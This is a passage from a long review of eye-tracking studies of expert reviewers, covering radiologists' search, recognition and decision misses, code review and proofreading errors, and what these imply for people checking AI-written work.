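# What eye-tracking studies of expert reviewers show about human checking of AI output

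## How eye trackers are used to study expert inspection

AI systems now write more code, mathematical proofs and research reports than the people who must approve them can easily check. A programmer may receive a change of several thousand lines, a mathematician a fifty-page argument, and an analyst a long report with a factual claim in nearly every sentence. They have to judge whether the work is sound, often only by reading it. Reviewers miss many errors that anyone would recognize if they looked at the right line with the right question in mind.

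Psychologists have studied what expert reviewers miss for decades, especially in radiology. Their main instrument is the eye tracker, which records many times a second where a person is looking. If the researcher also knows where the errors are, the recording shows whether the reviewer looked at or near an error they didn't report. Most of this evidence concerns medical scans, human-written code and printed text. Studies of people checking AI output are newer and fewer, so much of what we can conclude about that work is inferred from the older tasks.

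### Why the eyes must move, and how a camera follows them

Sharp vision comes only from the fovea, a small patch near the centre of the retina that is dense with the cells that resolve detail. *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* (Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues, 2025) compares the area it covers to a thumbnail at arm's length, which is an angle of about 2°. In *Identifying Lines and Interpreting Vertical Jumps in Eye Tracking Studies*, Shamy and Feitelson seated their participants an average of 69 cm from the screen. At that distance, 2° makes a circle about 2.4 cm across, which covers roughly four lines of 13-point text. Vision gets steadily coarser outside that circle, so a reviewer has to aim the fovea at one spot after another to read the page.

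The eye moves across a page or image in jumps, called saccades, with pauses between them, called fixations. A fixation usually lasts 200 to 500 milliseconds, during which the person takes in detail from one spot. A saccade lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds, and the person sees almost nothing until it ends.

Most eye trackers shine infrared light on the eyes from a lamp near the screen, and a camera films the pupil and the bright point of light reflected by the cornea. As the eye turns, the centre of the pupil shifts relative to the reflection, and software converts the shift into a position on the screen. To calibrate the tracker, the person first looks at a series of dots (typically 5, 9 or 13) in known positions. The output is a list of times and coordinates, with more than 100,000 entries for half an hour at 60 samples a second.

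Researchers summarise this list with a few quantities. They first mark out areas of interest, which are regions they want to analyse separately, such as a line of code, a paragraph or a patch of lung. Dwell time is the total time the eyes spend in a region. Coverage is the share of the material that came within a set distance of any fixation. Both measures need precise definitions. In a chest X-ray study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), the researchers drew a box round each lesion, added a margin of 50 pixels (about 1.1° at their viewing distance) and counted all gaze inside the enlarged box as dwell time. To measure coverage, they laid a grid of 50-pixel cells over the lungs and calculated the proportion of cells the gaze path crossed.

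An eye tracker can place the gaze on the wrong line of code even when it performs as advertised. Manufacturers mostly claim an accuracy of 0.5° to 1°, and at a viewing distance of 69 cm, half a degree is 6 mm, about the height of one line of 13-point text. Shamy and Feitelson tested this by having 17 students count or look for letters in one particular line, so the correct gaze position was known. For most participants, the recorded fixations were above the line, sometimes well above it. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026), a study of novice programmers, found that some recorded gaze points fell on the white space beside the code. Calibration also drifts during a session. Software can partly correct the drift for prose by assuming that people read line by line, but people reading code jump around, and Grabinger and colleagues report that most correction algorithms for code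 stay below 70% accuracy. Findings about a whole function or a region of the screen are therefore more reliable than findings about a single line.

### What counts as a pause, and how far it reaches

Researchers also have to choose the shortest pause that counts as a fixation, and there is no standard value. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) cites guidelines of 100 to 300 milliseconds and uses 200. Medical studies vary more widely. *Eye‐Tracking Analysis in Surface‐Guided Radiation Therapy Positioning* (2025) counts any pause of at least 10 milliseconds, while *Gaze Mapping and Observational Behavior During Nasal Endoscopy* (2026) requires 600, for images shown for two seconds. A 250-millisecond glance at an abnormality would count as a fixation under the 10-millisecond threshold but not the 600-millisecond one.

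In *Data Analysis Tools Affect Outcomes of Eye-Tracking Studies* (2024), Dörzapf, Peitek and colleagues tried to measure how much the choice of analysis software affects a study's results. They took the raw recordings behind three published analyses of programmers and ran them through two freely available programs at default settings. One of the original analyses had found that more effective programmers make shorter fixations, but PyGaze produced a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Some results held up with both programs, including the finding that novices made more fixations than experts. The default settings may simply have suited the recordings badly, in which case the original results would stand. Readers of the literature often can't tell, because 32 of the 97 software studies they surveyed do not name the analysis tool.

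The distance from a fixation at which something counts as seen makes an even larger difference. Radiologists who screen for lung cancer scroll through a CT scan, a stack of up to a thousand cross-sectional images, looking for small nodules. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) compares two estimates of how much of the lung they search. One research group assumed that each fixation covers a field of 5° and estimated that radiologists had searched 69% of the lung. Another assumed 2.6° and estimated 26.7%. A 5° circle has almost four times the area of a 2.6° circle. The groups used different readers and scans, so the assumption may not explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain most of it.

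For CT, the 2.6° figure seems better supported than the 5° figure. The 5° figure comes from ordinary chest X-rays, where a window of that size covers the vast majority of nodules that people can detect. The 2.6° figure comes from CT itself. Researchers measured how far each nodule was from the point of gaze when the radiologist recognised it, and 99.8% of the detected nodules fell within 2.6°. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, gives similar values of 5° for X-rays and 2.7° for CT. The CT measurements may still understate the distance, because a radiologist could half-notice a nodule from further away and look towards it before recognising it.

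No single radius suits every kind of material. A letter that is easy to read on its own, slightly to the side of the point of gaze, becomes hard to make out between two other letters, an effect called crowding. According to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026), crowding gets worse when the neighbours resemble the target, when they are closer to it, and when the whole group is further from the point of gaze. By these rules, a wrong minus sign in a dense formula should be unreadable until the eye lands almost on top of it, so a small radius is the better choice when computing coverage for algebra or code.

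It is sensible to repeat the analysis with several radii to check whether the result depends on the choice. One group did this for breast tomosynthesis, a layered X-ray of the breast, and coverage stayed under 30% even with a generous radius of 5°, so the low figure was not due to choosing a small radius.

### Looking and noticing

Researchers infer thought from eye movements by assuming that people process what they look at for as long as they look at it. This "eye-mind assumption" holds often enough to be useful, but people sometimes look at things without processing them or think about things they aren't looking at.

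People can look at something without noticing it. Readers can let their minds wander while their eyes keep moving down the page. Hooge and colleagues point out that participants in laboratory search tasks sometimes fixate the target, carry on searching and come back to it later. In one well-known experiment, most radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had put in a lung scan.

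People can also notice something without looking directly at it. Williams and Drew describe an experiment in which readers saw chest X-rays for only 200 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and still detected 70% of the nodules. In a similar test, breast imaging specialists who saw mammograms for 250 milliseconds could tell normal from abnormal ones at better than chance, but they did no better than chance at locating the abnormality.

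This ability probably doesn't extend to code or proofs, because a loop that runs one step too far looks just like a correct loop, whereas a tumour changes how an image looks. Shamy and Feitelson think their participants used peripheral vision to find a target line, but the cue in those cases was bold type or an indent, which is part of the layout rather than the line's meaning.

Gaze data are better at showing that a reviewer did not check something than at showing that they did. If a reviewer's eyes never came close enough to a line to make out its symbols, we can be fairly confident that the reviewer did not check it. But a reviewer who looks at a line for a long time may be thinking about it carefully or thinking about something else. To help resolve this ambiguity, researchers collect other data alongside gaze, for instance by asking people to think aloud.

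### Scoring a reviewer

Researchers also have to compare the recording with what the reviewer reported. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports, and specificity is the share of correct items that the reviewer passes. In an invented example, two people each check the same 200 functions, 40 of which contain an error.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions reported | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
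| Faulty functions missed | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Sound functions passed | 144 of 160 | 112 of 160 |
| Sound functions reported (false alarms) | 16 of 160 | 48 of 160 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.38 | −0.38 |

Anyone who counted only the errors found would prefer B. But B has also raised three times as many false alarms, and the two are equally good at telling faulty functions from sound ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with judgements under uncertainty, expresses that ability as discriminability:

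d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of faulty items reported and F is the share of sound items reported. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For A, the score is z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.524 + 1.282, or 1.81. For B, it is z(0.90) − z(0.30) = 1.282 + 0.524, also 1.81. A reviewer who guessed at random would score zero.

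What separates A from B is the decision criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting an error:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive value means that the reviewer is reluctant to report errors, and a negative value means that the reviewer reports them readily. This matters for any proposed improvement to reviewing, because a warning to be more suspicious can make a reluctant reviewer report more readily, and so catch more errors, without making the reviewer any better at recognising them.

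Calculating d′ requires a count of sound items, but these often can't be counted in long material because a radiologist may mark any spot in a lung and a reader may object to any phrase in a report. Researchers instead report false alarms per case. In *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, for example, readers found 70% of the nodules and raised fewer than one false alarm for every ten lungs.

These calculations require knowing which errors are present, and nobody knows that for ordinary code. Researchers therefore usually plant errors, so that they can measure the share found and vary one thing at a time. In *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* (2026), researchers inserted artificial lesions into simulated breast images of different densities, and the six observers' eyes took longer to land on a lesion when the surrounding tissue was denser. With real patients, it would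 have been hard to separate the effect of the tissue from differences between the tumours.

Planting errors makes a study somewhat less realistic. A planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one that arises naturally, and participants who know they are in an experiment tend to expect errors. Detection rates for planted errors are good for comparing two ways of reviewing, but less reliable for predicting what the same person would catch in everyday work.

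### The four tasks and the people who do them

Most of the research concerns four kinds of inspection. One is reading scans, in which radiologists search an image, in no fixed order, for abnormalities whose general appearance they know from training. Researchers usually compare experts, who are qualified radiologists, with trainees or students.

A code reviewer has to work out what a program will do and whether it should do that, and finding an error may require comparing two distant parts of the code. Studies of programmers also define "expert" more loosely. Grabinger and colleagues count both professional developers and graduate students with extensive programming knowledge as experts, and studies mostly classify people by background, such as years of experience or occupation, instead of testing their skill.

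Proofreading means comparing the words on the page with the words that should be there. Almost any fluent adult has years of reading practice, so proofreading studies can use university students and seldom include professional proofreaders. Checking a mathematical proof means deciding whether each step follows from what came before. Studies of this task compare research mathematicians with undergraduates. Of the four tasks, proof checking is probably the closest to judging a long AI-written argument, and it has been studied the least with eye tracking.

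Samples are small in nearly all of these studies, because experts' time is expensive and every session needs a calibrated machine and someone to run it. *On Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* (Grabinger, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 software papers and found an average of 29 participants; 46% of the studies had 20 or fewer, and 83% had 40 or fewer. The radiation therapy study with the 10-millisecond rule had six. Samples this small reliably show only large effects, and a researcher who compares many measures will find some differences by chance. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* had 32 participants, and only some of the differences it found remained significant under a stricter test that accounted for the number of comparisons.

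Many experimenters also show only a still image of a short piece of code, because most of the software that eye-tracker manufacturers supply can't handle scrolling and long programs tire participants. Few of these experiments come close to the task of reviewing a change of several thousand lines.

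## Three ways to miss an error: not looking, not recognising, dismissing

A radiologist who fails to report a tumour visible on a scan may never have looked at it, may have looked at it without noticing anything unusual, or may have studied it and decided it was harmless. The written report looks the same in all three cases, but researchers can roughly tell them apart with a gaze recording. They mostly use a classification that Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody published in 1978.

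### Sorting misses by dwell time

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked radiologists' eyes during a search for lung nodules on chest X-rays. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers classified each nodule a radiologist failed to report. If no fixation came within 2.8° of the nodule, it was a search miss. If the eyes came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a recognition miss, because the radiologist presumably hadn't picked the nodule out from the shadows around it. If the eyes stayed longer, it was a decision miss, where the radiologist had picked the nodule out but wrongly judged it normal.

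About 30% of the misses were search misses, 25% were recognition misses and 45% were decision misses, so the radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that later studies of bone, breast and lung images found the three kinds in roughly equal numbers, which means reviewers had still looked at about two thirds of the abnormalities they missed. In 1989 Kundel, Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski reported that long dwell times mark both the nodules radiologists miss and the normal spots they report by mistake.

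*Detection or decision errors?* (Manning, Ethell and Donovan, 2004) reports that radiologists had looked at an even larger share of the nodules they missed. Seven experienced radiologists read 120 chest X-rays containing 81 nodules and missed 27% of the nodules. The study tracked the eyes of four of them on 45 of the images. These four had looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, about half as long as they spent on the nodules they reported. In 65% of the misses, the dwell time was over one second, the study's threshold for a decision miss.

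Manning and colleagues scored each nodule's conspicuity from its size, contrast, edge sharpness and surrounding clutter. The scores of missed and detected nodules did not differ significantly, and the score explained less than 1% of the variation in how the radiologists rated the nodules. The nodules covered a limited range of sizes and contrasts, so a set with more faint ones might have shown a stronger link. Manning and colleagues attribute the misses to an overlap between a radiologist's mental pictures of nodules and of harmless structures, which can make a clearly visible nodule pass for normal anatomy.

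Four people is a very small sample, but a larger study from the same year had similar results. In *Categories of observer error from eye tracking and AFROC data*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004) tracked the eye movements of eight radiologists, eight radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) and eight novices. The radiologists missed 41% of the nodules and the novices 45%. Search misses were in the minority in every group, and decision misses were the most common kind. Whenever someone looked at a spot for more than three seconds and then passed it as normal, they were wrong.

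### What changes with expertise

If experts missed less because they searched better, search misses should make up a smaller share of their errors. In *Looking for cancer*, Donovan and Litchfield (2013) tested four groups of ten people on 30 chest X-rays with 28 nodules in total, so each group had 280 chances to find a nodule. The experts were eight consultant radiologists and two radiographers qualified to report on images. Donovan and Litchfield classed a miss as a decision miss if the person had looked at the nodule for more than one second.

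| Group | Nodules missed, of 280 | Search misses | Recognition misses | Decision misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 157 | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| First-year radiography students | 102 | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| Third-year radiography students | 78 | 17% | 29% | 54% |
| Experts | 77 | 17% | 48% | 35% |

The third-year students missed half as many nodules as the complete beginners, and they had fewer misses of every kind. Even the beginners had looked at nearly four fifths of the nodules they missed, so the students had probably learned mostly how to tell a nodule from normal anatomy.

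The last two rows are harder to interpret. The experts missed almost exactly as many nodules as the third-year students, but far more of their misses count as recognition misses. They may really have failed to recognise more nodules and wrongly dismissed fewer. But the difference could also come entirely from their speed, since they spent an average of 3.1 seconds on a nodule and the students spent 4.3. If an expert decides in 0.8 seconds that a shadow is harmless, a one-second cut-off misclassifies that decision as a failure to recognise.

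### Where the cut-offs come from

The minimum dwell time for a decision miss varies between authors. Brunyé and colleagues report that the 1978 study used 600 milliseconds, but Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, gives the threshold from the same line of research as 480. Manning and colleagues cite 900 milliseconds as the minimum for detecting a nodule and one second as the point beyond which a look involves recognition. Donovan and Litchfield took their one-second threshold from a 2005 study of mammograms. A missed nodule with a dwell time of 700 milliseconds would be a decision miss under the 1978 threshold and a recognition miss under Donovan and Litchfield's.

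Some evidence supports a time limit of this kind. Brunyé and colleagues describe a follow-up to the 1978 study in which looking for more than 300 milliseconds did not improve recognition but did improve the decision. That fits the idea that recognising something is quick and judging it takes longer. Manning and colleagues also found that radiologists looked for less than a second at 80% of the places they correctly passed as normal, and for more than a second at nearly 80% of the places they reported, rightly or wrongly. One second is therefore a reasonable threshold for a chest X-ray. But the radiologists also looked for more than a second at a fifth of the places they correctly passed, so a long look is weak evidence that the person suspected anything.

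Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, object to any single dwell-time cut-off, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. They discuss an attempt to do without one, in which radiologists described their search aloud while reading chest X-rays with more than one abnormality. The researchers counted a decision miss only if the radiologist had said something that showed a conscious judgement. Decision misses then made up a smaller share of misses than dwell times had suggested, so some of the long looks probably involved no conscious judgement. But the radiologists overlooked fewer abnormalities when they had to speak, so their spoken reports don't show exactly what happens in a silent reading.

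A miss is classed as a search miss based on how close the reader's gaze came to the error, not how long it stayed there. The 1978 rule uses a circle 5.6° across, while the main CT study used one 2.6° across, so some of the CT study's search misses would have counted as one of the other two kinds under the 1978 rule.

### Multiplying the stages: lung nodules on CT

The shares of the three kinds of miss differ greatly between chest X-rays, which a reader can cover in half a minute, and CT stacks, which take several minutes. In *Searching in Three Dimensions*, Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011) gave five radiologists three minutes for each of 12 shortened lung scans, each with about ten artificial nodules inserted. The radiologists never looked at 46% of the nodules they missed and looked only briefly at another 44%. Only 9% were decision misses. The inserted nodules may have been unusually easy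 to identify, but the format is also a plausible cause. In an X-ray, ribs and blood vessels overlap the nodule and make it ambiguous, while a CT slice separates them. A nodule on CT is therefore easier to judge once found, but there is much more to search.

The proportions of each type of miss differ for other kinds of layered image, so a share measured on one task can't simply be applied to another, even within radiology. Williams and Drew describe a study of virtual colonoscopy, in which the reader watches a simulated flight through the colon. There were almost no search misses, presumably because the flight takes the reader past everything, and most misses were recognition misses. In breast tomosynthesis, readers' misses of tiny calcium deposits were split evenly between search and recognition, while those of larger masses were mainly recognition misses.

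*Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (2015), by Geoffrey Rubin and colleagues, provides the fullest measurements for CT and is the source of the 26.7% estimate of lung coverage. Thirteen radiologists each read 40 lung scans in which the researchers had randomly placed a total of 157 synthetic nodules, each 5 millimetres across. The study counted lung tissue as searched if it was within about 3 centimetres of any point of gaze (the 2.6° circle), and the radiologists found almost no nodules outside that volume.

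The radiologists spent an average of 3 minutes and 16 seconds on a scan. Each reader's searched volume contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules. The share of those nodules that the reader reported ranged from 47 of 100 to 103 of 124. The weakest reader found 47 nodules and the best found 114. Readers who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules (correlation 0.62), but with only 13 readers that figure is imprecise.

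A reader's overall detection rate is the product of two shares:

share found = share inside the searched volume × share of those reported

For the weakest reader, this works out as

100/157 × 47/100 = 0.64 × 0.47 = 0.30

The published figures are ranges across readers, so attributing these numbers to one person is an inference. It is fairly safe, because the lowest recognition rate (47 of 100) and the lowest overall result (47 of 157) both count 47 reported nodules. By the same reasoning, the reader who reported 103 of 124 found about 103 of 157 in total, or 66%. The best overall result was 114, so the reader who was best at recognising nodules did not find the most.

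| | Inside the searched volume | Reported, of those inside | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest reader (inferred) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Best at recognising (inferred) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average of 13 readers | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

*Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening* (Rubin, 2015), a review that includes this study, gives the averages. They imply that of every 100 nodules, 25 were outside the searched volume and 26 were inside it but went unreported. Search misses were therefore about half of all misses, close to the 46% that Drew and colleagues found. The study did not separate recognition misses from decision misses.

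A reader who covers three quarters of the nodules and recognises two thirds of those finds only half of all the nodules, even though both rates are moderately good. Multiplying the two rates also shows where a particular reader has most to gain. The weakest reader covered 100 nodules and recognised 47% of them. They would have found 74 if they had covered every nodule and recognised the same share, and 83 if they had covered the same 100 but recognised 83% of them.

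But these calculations assume that one share can change without affecting the other, which may not be true. A reader who covers more of the lung in the same three minutes has less time for each part of it, and might recognise less. Searching and recognising also overlap. In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) note that readers searched about a quarter of the lung but covered three quarters of the nodules, and cite this as an example of experts learning where they needn't look. That explanation doesn't fit well here, because the nodules were placed at random and knowing where real ones tend to grow would not have helped. More likely, the nodules drew the readers' eyes. A reader who half-notices a pale dot will look straight at it, and one who marks a nodule almost certainly looks at it while doing so. The share of nodules covered therefore reflects some recognition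 as well as searching.

Most nodules as small as 5 millimetres are benign, so the low detection rates don't mean that radiologists miss half of all lung cancers. Rubin reports that in follow-up rounds of two large screening trials, radiologists detected about 94% to 96% of the lesions that proved to be cancer.

### Whether a missed nodule leaves a trace

A recognition miss is supposed to mean that the radiologist didn't detect the nodule at all. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*. Six radiologists and six people without medical training looked for nodules in 18 chest CTs, half of them normal. The abnormal scans contained 16 nodules, and the radiologists missed 59% of them. The researchers compared each person's eye-tracking data at the missed nodules with their data at the same locations in the normal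 scans.

| | Missed nodules | Normal tissue | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, dwell time | 228 ms | 175 ms | 0.005 |
| Radiologists, pupil area | 1,446 pixels | 1,349 pixels | 0.04 |
| Controls, dwell time | 197 ms | 180 ms | 0.64 |
| Controls, pupil area | 1,426 pixels | 1,714 pixels | 0.23 |

The radiologists looked at missed nodules for 53 milliseconds longer than at normal tissue, and their pupils were larger, which can be a sign of arousal. The controls showed no significant difference on either measure. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that part of a radiologist's visual system detects nodules the radiologist isn't conscious of, and that this ability comes from training in radiology.

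The dwell-time result is interesting, but the conclusion is too strong for six people. The pupil data look especially unreliable. The controls' pupil areas differed by 288 pixels, about three times the radiologists' difference of 97 and in the opposite direction, but this was not statistically significant. If a gap that large can be noise, the radiologists' smaller gap isn't convincing. The claim about training has a separate problem, because the tests compared missed nodules with normal tissue within each group. A significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, and with six people the tests could easily have missed a real effect among the controls.

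It is also hard to know whether the detection was non-conscious. A radiologist might briefly notice a dot, think it too small to mention and scroll on. A dwell time of 228 milliseconds is about one short fixation, which leaves little time for such a thought but doesn't rule it out.

If the dwell-time result holds up in a larger sample, the line between recognition and decision misses becomes less clear. A 228-millisecond look is far too short to count as a decision miss by any of the usual cut-offs, but the nodule seems to have had some effect on the radiologist. These looks are less than a tenth as long as the 3.1 seconds that Manning and colleagues measured on X-rays. A nodule may be on the screen for only a moment as someone scrolls through a CT stack, so a one-second cut-off that suits X-rays could make nearly every CT miss look like a recognition miss.

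DiGirolamo hopes to use this effect in a tool that catches abnormalities the radiologist has passed as normal. He plans to feed gaze and pupil data into AI models, according to Popular Science's *Pigeons are surprisingly good at detecting cancer*. Dwell time alone probably couldn't flag an individual nodule, because the average difference of 53 milliseconds is small compared with the hundreds of milliseconds by which fixations ordinarily vary.

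### Each kind of miss needs a different remedy

The only way to prevent a search miss is to get the reviewer to look in the right place. Reviewers can't rely on their own sense of what they have skipped, because people remember poorly where they looked. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A record of where the reviewer has looked, or a fixed order of inspection, would be more dependable than the reviewer's sense of having finished. Experts are often right to skip parts of an image, so full coverage isn't necessarily the aim.

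Looking in more places does not prevent a recognition miss, because the reviewer has already looked at the error. The reviewer has to learn what the target looks like, or somebody has to make it stand out more. Rubin reports that radiologists detect substantially more nodules when software merges several neighbouring CT slices into one picture that keeps the brightest value at each point. In the merged picture, a blood vessel tends to look like a line, while a nodule still looks like a dot.

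A clearer image may not prevent a decision miss because, as Manning and colleagues point out, it also sharpens the normal structures that resemble nodules. They suggest a second reader, computer assistance, or feedback that teaches people how often they are wrong. They would teach, for example, that the longer someone deliberates before passing a spot as normal, the more likely they are to be mistaken. Researchers have also tried showing radiologists where their gaze had lingered. Telling radiologists to be more suspicious in general would only shift their decision criterion, so it would prevent some decision misses but cause more false alarms.

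Ordinary records can only partly establish which kind of miss is most common. Rubin describes a review of 104 patients whose lung cancer was found at a repeat screening. In 23% of cases, the cancer was not visible on the previous scan. In another 23%, the radiologist had identified the lesion but not classified it as malignant, which was a failure of judgement. In the remaining 54%, the lesion was visible but the radiologist had not identified it. Without eye tracking, we can't tell how many of those radiologists never looked at the lesion and how many looked at it but saw nothing wrong.

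### Code and text

Researchers have also used the classification outside medicine. Donovan and Litchfield cite a study of airport baggage screening in which, as in radiology, people had often looked at the targets they missed. Psychologists have applied it to searches for a letter T among Ls in simple displays. According to Adamo and colleagues, about half of the misses of a second T were search misses, more than is usual for X-rays. But nobody seems to have used it to sort the errors that people miss in code or continuous text, so we don't know whether people who approve faulty AI-written code have mostly skipped the faulty line or read it and accepted it.

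The three kinds of miss should still apply to code. A reviewer might never scroll to a faulty function, read a wrong comparison sign as the right one, or notice the wrong sign but mistakenly judge it harmless. But the cut-offs would not transfer. At typical fixation lengths, a line of code that takes five fixations to read holds the gaze for one to two and a half seconds. A one-second rule would therefore count almost any faulty line that a reviewer read but did not report as a decision miss, even if the reviewer noticed nothing odd about it.

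Some errors also have no single location. With a delocalised defect, such as a function that returns metres to one that expects feet, each line looks correct by itself. A reviewer could spend a long time on both functions without connecting them, and dwell time would not show whether they had. A missing safety check is an even harder case, because there is nothing on the screen to look at.

A version for code would probably need to drop the fixed time limit. Researchers could compare how long a reviewer spends on a faulty line and on sound lines of similar length and difficulty, as DiGirolamo and colleagues did with nodules and normal tissue. They would also have to ask reviewers afterwards whether they had noticed anything about the faulty line, since a programmer may reread a line because it looks wrong or because it is hard to follow.

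## Reading what should be there: expectation and proofreading

A radiologist can mistake a nodule for normal anatomy because the two look alike. Readers also miss errors that don't resemble anything correct, such as a word printed twice in a row, often while looking straight at them.

Eye tracking shows that skilled readers look directly at most words, spend longer on rare ones, and usually slow down or turn back almost at once when a word doesn't fit. Kenneth Goodman was therefore mostly wrong when he argued in 1967 that skilled readers sample a few cues from the page and guess the rest, which would have explained why they miss misprints. They do skip many short words. *One Page of Text* (Strukelj and Niehorster, 2018) cites skipping rates of about 76% for words of one or two letters, 42% for words of four letters and 5% for words of nine or ten. But people can usually identify a short word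 just to the right of where they are looking. Even when the context makes a word highly predictable, they tend to skip it only if the word they can see there is the one they expected.

Readers can miss a doubled word even when they seem this thorough. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews the experiments investigating why.

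### The doubled "the"

In 2019 Staub, Dodge and Cohen tracked the eye movements of 51 students as each read 108 sentences, one at a time. After 72 of the sentences, the students answered a question about the content, which encouraged them to read for meaning. After the other 36, they said whether anything had been wrong with the sentence. Each of these 36 had four versions, and each student saw nine sentences in each version. Huang and Staub describe a follow-up with 17 children aged seven and eight.

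| Version | Example | Students who reported an error | Children who reported an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | jumped off the swing | 3% | 17% |
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 46% | 18% |
| Omitted "the" | jumped off swing | 67% | 31% |
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | 90% | 70% |

The students missed more than half of the repeated "the"s, even though they knew they would sometimes have to report errors. People reading for pleasure or information probably miss more.

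Skipping one copy only partly explained why the students missed a repeated "the", although Staub and colleagues had expected it to be the reason. The students' eyes landed on both copies in 20% of the sentences, and they noticed the error in 66% of those cases. When their eyes landed on only one copy, they noticed it about 40% of the time. They noticed a repeated noun about 90% of the time, whether they had looked at one copy or both.

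Based on the published percentages, the students' eyes had landed on at least one copy of "the" in about nine out of ten misses. The two copies together were only about 2° wide, roughly the width of sharp vision. Under the rules radiologists use, almost none of these misses would count as search misses.

The eye movements also gave no sign that the students had half-noticed the errors they missed. When they missed a repeated "the", they did not look at either copy for a statistically different time, or look back at a statistically different rate, than they did with a single "the" in a correct sentence. When they noticed the repetition, they spent longer on both copies. By contrast, radiologists in the lung scan study looked slightly longer at nodules they missed than at normal tissue. An average can hide a small effect, and Huang and Staub suggest that recordings of brain activity might still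 reveal one. But software that looked for hesitation in a reader's gaze would have had very little to detect.

Reading slowly doesn't seem to help people notice errors much. Students who read more slowly were better at noticing a repeated "the", but the correlation was weak (0.26) and only marginally significant, and there was no such link for an omitted "the". The children read very slowly and often looked at both copies of the word, yet they reported a repeated "the" about as often as they objected to a correct sentence.

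### Inferring what the writer meant

One explanation is that readers treat what they see as imperfect evidence of what the writer meant. Writers make slips, and readers' own eyes and attention are unreliable too. Edward Gibson and colleagues proposed in 2013 that readers allow for both by unconsciously weighing what they saw against what they would expect a writer to say. Psychologists call this the noisy-channel or rational-inference account, and it rests on Bayes' rule:

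P(intended | perceived) = P(perceived | intended) × P(intended) / P(perceived)

The left-hand side is the probability that the writer intended a particular sentence, given what the reader perceived. It is high when the sentence was likely in the first place and a common slip could have turned it into what the reader perceived.

The same rule can show why a reader might discount a doubled word. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that one "the" in a thousand is really printed twice. If it is, the reader has the impression of seeing it twice 95% of the time. If it isn't, the reader still gets that impression 2% of the time, because of an error in the control of their own eyes. When a reader has the impression of a doubled word, the probability that it is really on the page is

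(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.00095 / 0.02093 ≈ 4.5%

The reader would be right to ignore the impression, because about 95% of such impressions would be false alarms.

Staub and colleagues think that "the" is especially prone to these false impressions. A reader often identifies it while still looking at the previous word, but then lands on it anyway because the eye movement fell short or was too late to cancel, and so takes in one "the" twice. This rarely happens with a longer, less common noun. If the rate of false impressions for a noun were 0.05% instead of 2%, the same calculation would give a probability of about 66% that the noun really was repeated, and the reader would have good reason to believe it. Readers may overlook an omitted "the" for a similar reason, because they assume that their eyes skipped it.

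Some experiments support the general account. Gibson and colleagues gave people sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", and many understood it as if "to" came before "the daughter". People were much less willing to ignore an extra "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", presumably because writers and readers lose small words more often than they add them. People also corrected implausible sentences less often when many of the other sentences in the experiment were implausible, as we would expect if they were adjusting to the material. However, the participants had to answer questions such as whether the daughter received something, so some may have noticed the error and deliberately answered according to what the writer must have meant.

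The results for "the" also fit the account less well than the example suggests. If readers supply missing words more readily than they ignore extra ones, they should miss an omitted "the" more often than a repeated one, but the students missed the repeated one more often. Staub's explanation about eye movements makes this result less surprising but doesn't predict it.

The students also didn't seem to adjust fully to the experiment. A repeated "the" appeared in nine of the 108 sentences, far more often than in ordinary print. Using that rate in the example instead of one in a thousand raises the probability that an apparent doubled word is real to about 81%. Either the students kept relying on their experience of ordinary reading, or false impressions occur much more than 2% of the time.

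The lack of any trace in the eye movements is a more serious difficulty. If a reader perceives an error and then corrects it, there should be some sign of trouble between the two steps. Huang and Staub answer that readers may not fit each word into the sentence before going on to the next. If readers can briefly hold two words before fitting them in, they can settle on a sensible combination before any difficulty arises. This would explain the data, but Huang and Staub devised the explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

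### Swapped words and wandering minds

Readers also miss words in the wrong order. In 2018, Mirault and colleagues asked people to judge quickly whether five-word sentences were grammatical. People wrongly accepted 12% to 16% of the sentences that swapping two words would fix, such as "The white was cat big". Their error rate was about 3% on correct sentences and on sentences that no swap could fix.

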